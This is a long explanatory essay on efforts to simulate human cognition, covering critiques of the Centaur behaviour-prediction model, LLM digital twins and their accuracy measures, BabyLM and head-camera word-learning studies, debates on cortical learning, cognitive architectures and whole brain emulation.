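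The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because the rest of the transcript still shows a participant ignoring the order and pressing other keys. Anyone predicting that participant's next key should disregard the order too. Doing so would be a fault in an assistant, but Binz's team trained Centaur to predict people. Deleting the instructions isn't decisive either, because a line such as "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree" still reveals most of how the task works. The bare key presses are the most informative of the three tests, since they show how much a model can predict from habit alone, at least in two tasks.

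Oh and Gobet repeated the exercise more systematically, with eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They measured what share of the models' advantage over guessing survived each change, so that 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than chance:

- without the instructions, 0.84;
- with the details of stimuli and outcomes blanked out as well ("some points", "a shape"), −0.12;
- with only the past choices and a minimal list of the available keys, −0.26.

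On this evidence, the shortcut theory is wrong for most of the experiments. The models predict nearly as well without the instructions, as Liu and Ding found, but they depend heavily on information about what the participant saw and what happened next. Xie and Zhu's result for past choices held in the two tasks of this kind they had examined, but not on average.

Still, the negative scores are a reason for caution. A model that only lacked information could guess and score 0. Scoring lower requires confident wrong predictions, which suggests that the blanked-out text led the models to make errors because it was unlike anything in their training. Some of the loss would then come from the strangeness of the text and not from the missing details.

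A second test avoids this problem. Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects. Trial order carries no information in that experiment, and shuffling it hardly changed the models' predictions. Shuffling did change their predictions in an experiment where each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that had learned only general habits of repeating and alternating would be expected to respond to shuffling similarly in both experiments.

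Binz's team had not replied to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's paper when the article appeared. The closest they have come to an answer is their later finding that Centaur improves on Llama in tasks it never trained on, which would be hard to explain if it had memorised only the quirks of particular experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the critics had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the programme. I think Oh and Gobet's results shift some of that burden back to the critics.

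### Playing the whole game

All these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the participant's real history up to that point. To stand in for human subjects, Centaur has to complete a whole session by itself, with its own choices as the history. Predicting single choices well doesn't guarantee that it can do this.

Suppose a player has two slot machines, and after 50 pulls the better machine becomes the worse one. The player pulls the initially better machine 55 times, notices the change, and pulls the other for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 pulls after the first. If the same program plays the game itself, it will pull one machine all 100 times, regardless of what either machine pays out.

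Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a game of this kind. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the models played the game themselves, Llama played more like the simulated learner. Centaur responded weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Centaur also made far more errors than people do on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it had not been trained on. In this test, people must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes.

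Binz and colleagues had also run whole sessions, with good results. In the two-step game, some of Centaur's runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as people's do. In the horizon task, where players have either one or six free choices between two machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Its tendency to try the less familiar machine was also similar to theirs. Namazova and colleagues looked at the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce its main effect, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. The similar totals are consistent with this, because players can earn similar totals with quite different patterns of play, but the two findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. Researchers who hope to try out an experiment on Centaur before paying human subjects need it to reproduce the pattern of play, because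 that is what experiments are designed to produce.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of its training data. Centaur had predicted people well in a test of how many digits they can remember. When the group made the lists longer, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, Bowers (2025) reported, and when they told it to respond within a millisecond, it could do that accurately too. The group's critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that Binz's team never put the model through severe tests and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. People forget digits, for example, because memory is limited. A theory of memory would predict trouble with 256 digits even if nobody had ever tried it, whereas Centaur had learned about forgetting only from records of people doing it.

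### Does prediction explain anything?

Orr and colleagues think that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition. A theory in their sense describes mechanisms, such as a memory store whose contents fade, and Centaur describes none. They also point out that nobody had given human subjects the text versions of the experiments that Centaur works with. In a go/no-go task, people have to hold back a key press they are about to make, but the text version has no time pressure and leaves little to hold back.

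Da Pelo and colleagues quantified a similar objection. From the standard theory of the two-step game, they derived the mechanisms a player should have: values that change after every outcome, planning that uses the odds of reaching each planet, and a memory that both holds information and has limited capacity. Centaur got credit only for holding information, which counts for a sixth of the total score.

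The number is less objective than it seems. Centaur failed the first item because its parameters stay fixed during a game, but a network can also track values in its temporary activity as it reads the transcript, and nobody has shown that Centaur doesn't do this. The list also assumes that the standard theory of the human player is right. The group's other evidence is that ordinary language models, given a description of the game's rewards, could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur. The group had to estimate these models' probabilities by asking each one the same question 150 times, and it warns against a strict comparison with Centaur's scores.

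Binz and colleagues accept that a predictive model is not yet a theory, and they offer an example of how one could lead to the other. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. As a formula, this fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur still did much better. (On a measure where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.)

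The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula, which fits on one line, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

This seems the best use for such a model. Centaur showed that something was left to explain here and where to look, though it didn't explain anything itself. Oh and Gobet recommend the same use, but only for the kinds of experiment that a model has trained on.

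### From crowds to individuals

A digital twin's task is harder than Centaur's, because the twin must predict a person's answer before it has seen them respond to anything similar. In the best-known early attempt, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents in 2024 from interviews with over 1,000 people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* that these agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Relative accuracy adjusts for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

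Because the interviews were not public, another group created Twin-2K-500, an open dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins built from it were 72% accurate, or 88% in relative terms, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the group tested. Both projects mostly used known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the underlying language models' training data.

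Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia Business School, included new and unpublished studies to get around this. After registering their plans in advance, they ran 19 sub-studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's full record of earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and had it answer the new questions as that person's digital twin. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, and the average correlation between their answers and the people's was 0.197.

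### What 75% accuracy can hide

The same predictions can have an accuracy of 75% and a correlation of only 0.2 with people's real answers. Suppose 75 out of 100 people say yes to a question. A program that predicts yes for everyone is right 75% of the time without using any information about individuals. Another program predicts no for 25 people, and 10 of them actually say no. Picking 25 people at random would have found about six, so this program's predictions do contain some information about individuals, and they have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers. But the program is wrong about 15 people who say yes and 15 who say no, so its accuracy is 70%, lower than the first program's.

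The Columbia study's definition of accuracy is more generous than counting correct answers. For each outcome, it is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin's and person's answers) / (range of the scale)

For a yes-or-no question, this is the share of correct answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that misses by one point still scores 0.83. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, a program that always chose the middle would score 0.75. In the data, random answers scored 0.629. In earlier research on the panel, people answered the same questions twice, and their two sets of answers matched at 0.817. The twins' 0.748 should therefore be compared with 0.629 and 0.817 rather than with 0 and 1.

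When Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and party, its accuracy was not significantly lower than with the full data. The hundreds of other answers helped the twins tell people apart, which improved the correlation, but did little to help them predict exact answers. For a measure of how much people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

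If answers followed a bell curve, a twin with a correlation of 0.2 would correctly predict which of two random people would score higher about 56% of the time. No twin could reach 100%, since people are inconsistent, but there is still a lot of room for improvement. However, the twins had no data on anyone's answers to the new questions. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need data from about 180 participants in the actual study to do as well. Park's group reported a higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Such a figure can be high even if an agent has no information about the individual, because almost everybody agrees more with some statements than with others.

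Errors about individuals did not cancel out in a large group. The twins' average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from asking only ten people. More personal data did not improve these averages. The twins' answers varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They did worse on political questions than on social ones, and they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views, including some whom surveys already struggle to reach.

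Binz and colleagues (2026) got an even less encouraging result with Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants. They added each participant's personal details, such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, to the start of the transcript and tested whether language models predicted that person's choices better. The effect was close to zero for every model, even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. This is compatible with the gain in correlation at Columbia. The Psych-201 transcripts already contain the person's earlier choices, which may be more useful for prediction than their age, and choices in a laboratory game may depend less on personality than opinions do.

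The same study suggests that developers are making the problem worse. Models that had only learned to predict text predicted people better than the assistants made from them in almost every comparison. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Binz and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers removes the human errors that a model had picked up from text. The Columbia twins were built on GPT-4.1, an assistant of this kind, which may have made them less accurate. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the base but found its performance unsatisfactory, perhaps because it was built on an older Llama model or because of how they had formatted the questions.

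*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of behaviour, ranks models separately on how well they predict individuals and how well they match the distribution of answers in a group. Both rankings are based on how often each model beats the others, so even the top model may still predict individuals poorly.

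## Can machines learn the way people learn?

The language model Centaur was fine-tuned on about ten million recorded choices from psychology experiments before it could predict how people play slot machines, whereas the players had only read some instructions. Two systems can behave alike at one moment even if they learned in very different ways, so matching people's final behaviour is not enough to simulate how they learn. Given about as much experience as a person gets, a simulation of learning should acquire about the same abilities and make similar mistakes along the way.

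### How many words does a child hear?

By age five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and process syntax much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on little text, compare children with Chinchilla, a 2022 model trained on 1.4 trillion words, about 28,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

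Newer models have widened the gap. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is typically three-quarters of a word, so this is about 11 trillion words, or about 225,000 times the child's total. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, which on the same assumption is about 540,000 times the child's total. The developers of the most capable models mostly do not publish their figures.

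These ratios compare different achievements. An LLM also learns law, chemistry, program code and dozens of languages. The child, however, has eyes and hands, lives among people who answer, and has a brain that evolution may have prepared for language. One way to find out how much each of these matters is to train a machine on only as much data as a child gets and see what it fails to learn.

### Grammar from 100 million words

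BabyLM does this with text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the fourth round. Teams may train on up to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one, and a new third track mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may go over the text repeatedly, but the total may not exceed a billion words, or 100 million in the 10-million-word track. The organisers introduced this cap in 2025 because teams with more computing power had been gaining an advantage from extra passes, and because no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times. A larger model may write text for the model being trained or grade its answers, as long as the model being trained has no access to the larger model's internal workings.

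A billion words is still 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. The organisers defend some repetition by arguing that people can go back to their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers do not justify this idea, and that a model which goes over its text ten times has more data, and more structured data, than an infant, who hears everything once.

The most common test of grammar uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. On BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 such pairs, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96%. So a model can come close to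 an individual person's score with about as many words as a child encounters, and it learns most of this from the first 10 million words.

It does much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give "Is the dog hungry?" But they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences of this kind to learn the right rule from examples, and must therefore be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, models trained on up to 100 million words hardly did better than chance at forming questions, and more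 text did not help. When networks trained on transcripts of talk with children were tested on which kind of rule they followed, they failed to follow the one that depends on sentence structure.

Some psycholinguists and philosophers think LLMs refute Chomsky. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't support this, since good performance still takes far more data than a person gets. They add that the results don't show a need for innate grammar either. Wilcox (2025), one of the organisers, thinks the first round showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human-scale data, though not yet by mechanisms plausible in a person. The two assessments can be reconciled, because general-purpose networks can learn common patterns such as agreement from modest amounts of text, but none has yet learned the rare ones. Their failure doesn't show that the rare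 patterns can't be learned from the same text, since a different learning method might succeed.

Changing a model's training text to suit a child makes surprisingly little difference. Two models were each trained on 4.3 million words, one on conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, and they got the same BLiMP score. Many teams have tried putting simple sentences before complex ones, without consistent gains. Bazin and colleagues infer that networks and infants learn by different computations. That may be right, but this evidence for it is weak, because researchers dispute how much children themselves depend on speech addressed to them. Tsimane children, in the Bolivian lowlands, hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

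Comparing the course of learning gives better evidence. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of human-likeness that the competition added that year. The tests check, for instance, whether a model assigns low probability to the words that slow human readers down, whether it learns words in the order that children do, and whether it shares people's preferences for the past tense of an invented verb like "veed". In the 10-million-word track, the winner on ordinary language tasks, whose training concentrated on the words it predicted badly, scored 58.3 on those tasks and 8.4 on human-likeness. The winner on human-likeness scored 53.2 on the language tasks and 31.5 on human-likeness. Evidently, a training method can improve a model's performance on language tasks without making it learn more like a child.

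Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe a model that led the multilingual track of the 2026 round when they submitted it, with an average of 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. Most of the improvement came from preparing the text. They joined short fragments into longer passages, had an existing LLM shorten them, and had it translate the result into Dutch and Chinese. The shortening removed every "uh" and "you know", along with much of the back-and-forth between speakers. This works well as engineering, but it is flawed as a model of childhood, because the LLM that edited the text had learned from trillions of words and children cope with the unedited version.

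### Words from a child's camera

A text model never has to work out what "ball" refers to. Researchers have studied this problem by putting cameras on children's heads and training neural networks on the recordings. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2024, using 61 hours of video from one child.

Their model consists of two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for whatever someone was saying at the time. Training adjusts the lists so that a frame ends up close to its own utterance and far from the others. If vᵢ is the list for frame i and uⱼ the list for utterance j, the model's probability that frame i belongs with utterance i is

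exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)

where vᵢ·uⱼ measures similarity and τ is a small constant, 0.07 in later versions. With only two utterances to choose from and similarities of 0.30 for the right one and 0.20 for the wrong one, the probability is about 81%. No single frame tells the model what "ball" means. But over thousands of pairs, balls turn up more often with "ball" than with other words, and training strengthens that link.

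The model was tested on 22 common words. Given a word and four pictures from the same child's videos, it picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did only modestly well on 64 other categories, using pictures from elsewhere.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with three children and 500 hours of video. On a harder test of 41 words, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43% for the three children. The third child's score may be lower because, as Vong and Lake noticed when they watched the videos, the parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Using about 3.5 times as much data from the first child raised the score on the original test only from 61.6% to 63.2%, but the pictures themselves may be hard to tell apart, since a large commercial-scale model reached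 only 66.7%.

A built-in assumption can help a little. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave a model a bias towards treating the scene as a set of lasting objects. This raised its score on the original test to 2.6 points above the 2024 model's.

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, had less encouraging results. It trained models on 863 hours of video from a collection covering 31 children, then tested them on common and rare words from the training speech and on eight grammatical constructions. Each question offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%. One type of model scored 53.6% and another 50.5%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs.

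Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what a child sees and what a child hears. They measured this connection by how much the similarity scores of true pairs differ from those of randomly shuffled pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193, and the children's videos 0.012. They then attached wrong captions to a growing share of the photographs. The first model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half the captions wrong, 61.2% with three-quarters wrong, and 48.8% with all of them wrong. Mismatches harm learning, but the method tolerates a great many of them, and sights and sounds in a child's ordinary surroundings match even less well.

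These findings are consistent with Vong's. His models learned some frequent nouns and recognised them mostly in familiar rooms, while Lin's test required knowledge that carries over to new pictures and whole sentences, as children's does. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models lack several things infants use, including the direction of a speaker's gaze, pointing, the effects of the child's own actions, and a memory long enough to connect a word with something that left the room a minute ago. A head camera records some of this poorly and some not at all, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap between the models and children comes from the learning method and how much from missing information.

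Researchers also sometimes give the machine help that a child never gets. *BabyVLM-V2*, a 2025 project of the same kind, used software to discard clips in which speech and picture seemed unrelated, and kept 138 of 478 hours. Sorting the relevant moments from the rest is a large part of what an infant has to learn.

### Learning on the spot

People also learn quickly as adults. After two minutes of explanation, someone can play a card game they have never seen before, though badly. LLMs have a comparable ability, called in-context learning, to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt while their parameters stay the same.

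Models trained on only as much text as a child hears mostly lack in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to replace some fine-tuning tests with simple prompts, but found that the models had seen too little text for this to work. They cite earlier research in which the circuits that support in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is nearly 40 times the number of words heard by a five-year-old, who can already learn new games.

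Large models have this ability, so they have to be compared with people on efficiency. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. The player must discover what the controls do and how to win, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. A program that wins by trying everything will therefore score badly. At the release, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored below 1%. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the result describes only the models of that spring. The scoring rule is the more lasting contribution, because it measures how much experience a learner needs as well as what it can eventually do.

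Learning also means giving up old beliefs at the right speed, and people tend to do this too slowly. In an experiment from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips. One was 70% red and 30% blue, and the other was the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The odds are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

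A good simulation should give the human answer here, so a model that calculates 97% has failed. A model can also react less than people do, as Centaur did when the slot machines were reversed. Researchers need to compare the model's estimate with people's after every chip, not only at the end. A program could report 75% after 12 chips because it had learned that people give that answer, and then respond to the thirteenth chip as no person would.

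### Does the cortex start empty?

How close a machine could come to human learning depends partly on how the human brain learns, which is disputed. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns from scratch, starting out like an untrained neural network. On this view, evolution supplied the cortex's general layout and learning rules, but no usable knowledge of faces, objects or grammar. Older structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain fixed reflexes and provide the signals that guide the cortex's learning.

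This is a stronger claim than saying that the brain is plastic. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* compares plasticity to a changeable variable in a computer program. A video game keeps changing a player's health score without learning anything about the world. So the undisputed fact that synapses change throughout life does not support either side.

The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly also believes the cortex learns from scratch. Those who reject the idea include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think natural selection built specialised modules into the mind, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. On this view, a newborn's cortex already does useful things, and experience only refines them.

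One argument for learning from scratch is that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure across regions with very different jobs, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The essay also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex as a general learner. The genome is also too small for genes to set each synapse individually. It holds about 6 billion bits, while the human cortex has something like 100 trillion synapses, more than 10,000 for each bit. A compact module might still fit in the genome, however, because a short program can specify a large structure.

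An experiment on newborn ferrets supports this side of the argument. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use these cells to see. Reading provides similar evidence in people. Literate adults have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, and writing is too recent for that patch to have evolved for reading.

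The opposing camp also has good evidence. Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists argue that infants start with core knowledge of objects, numbers and agents. Infants a few months old look longer when a solid object seems to pass through another. They have had months to learn this, but newly hatched chicks have not. In one experiment, chicks had seen almost nothing except the object they had imprinted on. When it was hidden behind one of two screens, they went to the screen that was large enough to conceal it. Also, in people blind since birth, some of the brain regions that respond to faces or places in sighted people respond to the same categories when those people touch or hear them, so visual experience can't have given those regions their roles.

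Defenders of learning from scratch can accept much of this. They agree that evolution fixes which brain regions connect to which, and a region with the right connections might specialise in faces whether the input comes by sight or touch. They can also attribute early abilities to older parts of the brain. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a crude detector outside the cortex makes newborns turn towards faces, which gives the cortex many faces to learn from. The Asterisk essay describes a 2012 program by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that extends this idea to several stages of learning. The program starts with a built-in detector for one thing moving another. Whatever causes the movement is probably a hand, so the program learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so it can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

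I find such chains the most plausible account of how a little innate structure could produce a lot of knowledge, but they also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can assign almost any early skill to the older structures. The chicks know something about hidden objects without having learned it, and no one has shown that the mammalian cortex lacks such knowledge. Settling this would require measuring what the cortex itself contributes in the first hours of life. If the cortex starts empty, a simulation might need only its learning rule, a set of guiding signals and experience, but if it contains modules, someone would have to copy or rediscover those too.

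### Which synapses should change?

Nobody knows the cortex's learning rule either. When a child throws a ball and misses, some of the synapses involved should become stronger and others weaker, but the miss doesn't indicate which, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

Engineers use backpropagation to work out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row, with strengths of 0.5 and 2. The output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, but it should have been 2. Raising the first strength by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2, whereas raising the second by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.05, so the first connection gets four times as much credit. The adjustment to the first connection therefore depends on the strength of the second. A computer can look that up, but a synapse has no obvious way of reading the strength of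 another synapse further along, and nerve fibres normally carry signals in one direction.

Researchers have proposed several ways the brain might manage without this. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapt to them. This works well on small problems but less well on large ones. Another candidate is dopamine, which reaches many synapses at once and signals that things went better than expected. The signal isn't specific to individual synapses, so a brain that relied on it alone would have to find out by trial and error which of its many recent changes had helped. The brain may combine several such methods, and backpropagation may be a reasonable approximation of what they achieve together.

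People also keep most of their old skills while learning new ones. Learning Spanish doesn't make an English speaker forget English. An ordinary neural network trained on one task and then another tends to lose the first skill, because the second round of training overwrites the numbers that stored it. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually prevent it by mixing old and new examples. Lin and colleagues, for instance, alternated three kinds of training for their more successful model.

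People experience events in order, but the brain may mix them up when it learns from them. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from the mixture. Recordings from sleeping rats show this kind of replay. DeepMind borrowed the idea for its 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. The program stored its past moves and kept practising on random samples of them.

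Developers still normally fix an LLM's parameters before releasing it, so the model keeps what it picks up in a conversation only in the text it can refer to. Asterisk's essay lists this among the main differences between LLMs and brains. There has been some small-scale progress. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that learned to match words to things from video recorded from a child's viewpoint, which it saw once and in the original order. This removes one unrealistic feature of the earlier experiments, in which models went through shuffled recordings many times.

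### Programs with explicit learning steps

Cognitive architectures are programs that implement a general theory of the mind. Their designers write out each learning step instead of training a large network. The two best known, ACT-R and Soar, continue the tradition of Newell and Simon.

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ACT-R. It keeps facts in one memory and if-then rules in another. How easily it retrieves a fact depends on the fact's activation, which in the basic version is

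activation = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times in seconds since each use of the fact. A phone number that someone used once, four seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.5), or −0.69. After 100 seconds the activation has dropped to −2.30. If the person then uses the number again and waits four seconds, it is −0.51, a little higher than after the first use. Lower activation means slower and less reliable recall, so the formula predicts both delays and errors. ACT-R also learns which rules to prefer. It corrects a rule's estimated usefulness after each reward, by the same formula that the slot-machine player used for payouts.

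Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell began in the early 1980s, learns when it gets stuck. If it has two possible moves in a puzzle and no rule for choosing between them, it sets a subgoal of deciding, and may try out both moves in a simulation. If one works, it stores a new rule recommending that move in similar situations. The next time, it can use the rule without deliberating, which is one explanation of why people get faster with practice.

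Because the steps are explicit, a psychologist can test each one against people's delays and mistakes. The disadvantage is that somebody usually has to write the starting rules and decide how the program represents the task. For example, an ACT-R model of the slot-machine player may learn to choose a machine in a convincingly human way, but only after a programmer has defined what a machine is.

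## Can a brain be copied in software?

A copy of a whole brain would not need a programmer to define what a slot machine is, because the original brain already has a way of representing one. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for making such copies, a process they called whole brain emulation. They assumed that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. The engineers would need rules for how each kind of part behaves and affects its neighbours, and a record of a particular brain's parts, their connections and their states. A computer could then update all the parts from moment to moment. If the record and the rules were good enough, the copy would think and act like the original without anyone programming it to.

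Emulators of old computers work on this principle. A program that reproduces the instructions and timing of a Commodore 64 can run games that its author has never seen. The emulator's author can look up what each instruction does, but neuroscientists have to measure what each kind of neuron does, and they don't know how much detail a copy needs. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or the copy may also need hormones, individual molecules, or the glial cells that surround and support neurons.

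*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain how an emulation differs from other simulations. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would include the synapses that store memories, so it would retrieve the person's own memory of the event or find that there is none.

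### Recording, mapping and running

Building an emulation takes three capabilities. Researchers must record a brain's activity, map its wiring and run a model based on both.

Researchers record brain activity in living animals. In calcium imaging, they alter an animal's genes so that its active neurons glow under a microscope. This method can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, but it is too slow to detect every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. Electrodes can detect spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time. As of 2025, nobody had recorded 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once.

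A brain can be mapped only after death. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them.

Programmers write equations for the neurons, connect the simulated neurons according to the map, and adjust the unknown quantities until the simulated activity resembles the recordings. They can then test the model on recordings they did not use to adjust it, or attach it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

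A map of the brain's wiring alone is not enough, as research on the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* shows. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. Much later, one group used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without passing through a synapse. Recordings alone are not enough either, since many different models could produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to do more experiments in which they switch neurons on or off and observe the effects, preferably in animals whose brains they later map.

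### From worm to human

Progress depends heavily on the size of the brain. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | all, in about ten worms | about half | 136 neurons that steer a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain photographed, corrections under way | about 80%, slowly | single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes still |
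| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | large parts of the brain, often without separating single neurons | whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% | about 1% | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% | at most hundreds | networks of human size, with mostly estimated wiring |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse's brain would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

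Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 assessment, expects a much steeper fall. His essay for Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that correcting the traces for a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. He now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough, or less than $1.50 per neuron. He bases this on three advances: a gel that swells brain tissue until ordinary light can reveal its connections, protein labels that give neurons distinguishable colours, and better tracing software. These methods are still unproven at that scale. The developers of the protein labels had demonstrated them on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and the whole brain is some 45,000 times larger.

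Computing power is less of an obstacle than people might expect. A single graphics processor can run a model of an entire insect brain. Simulating a mouse brain would take one or two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest chips held in 2025, but one of those chips could do the arithmetic fast enough. Also in 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Other groups have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain.

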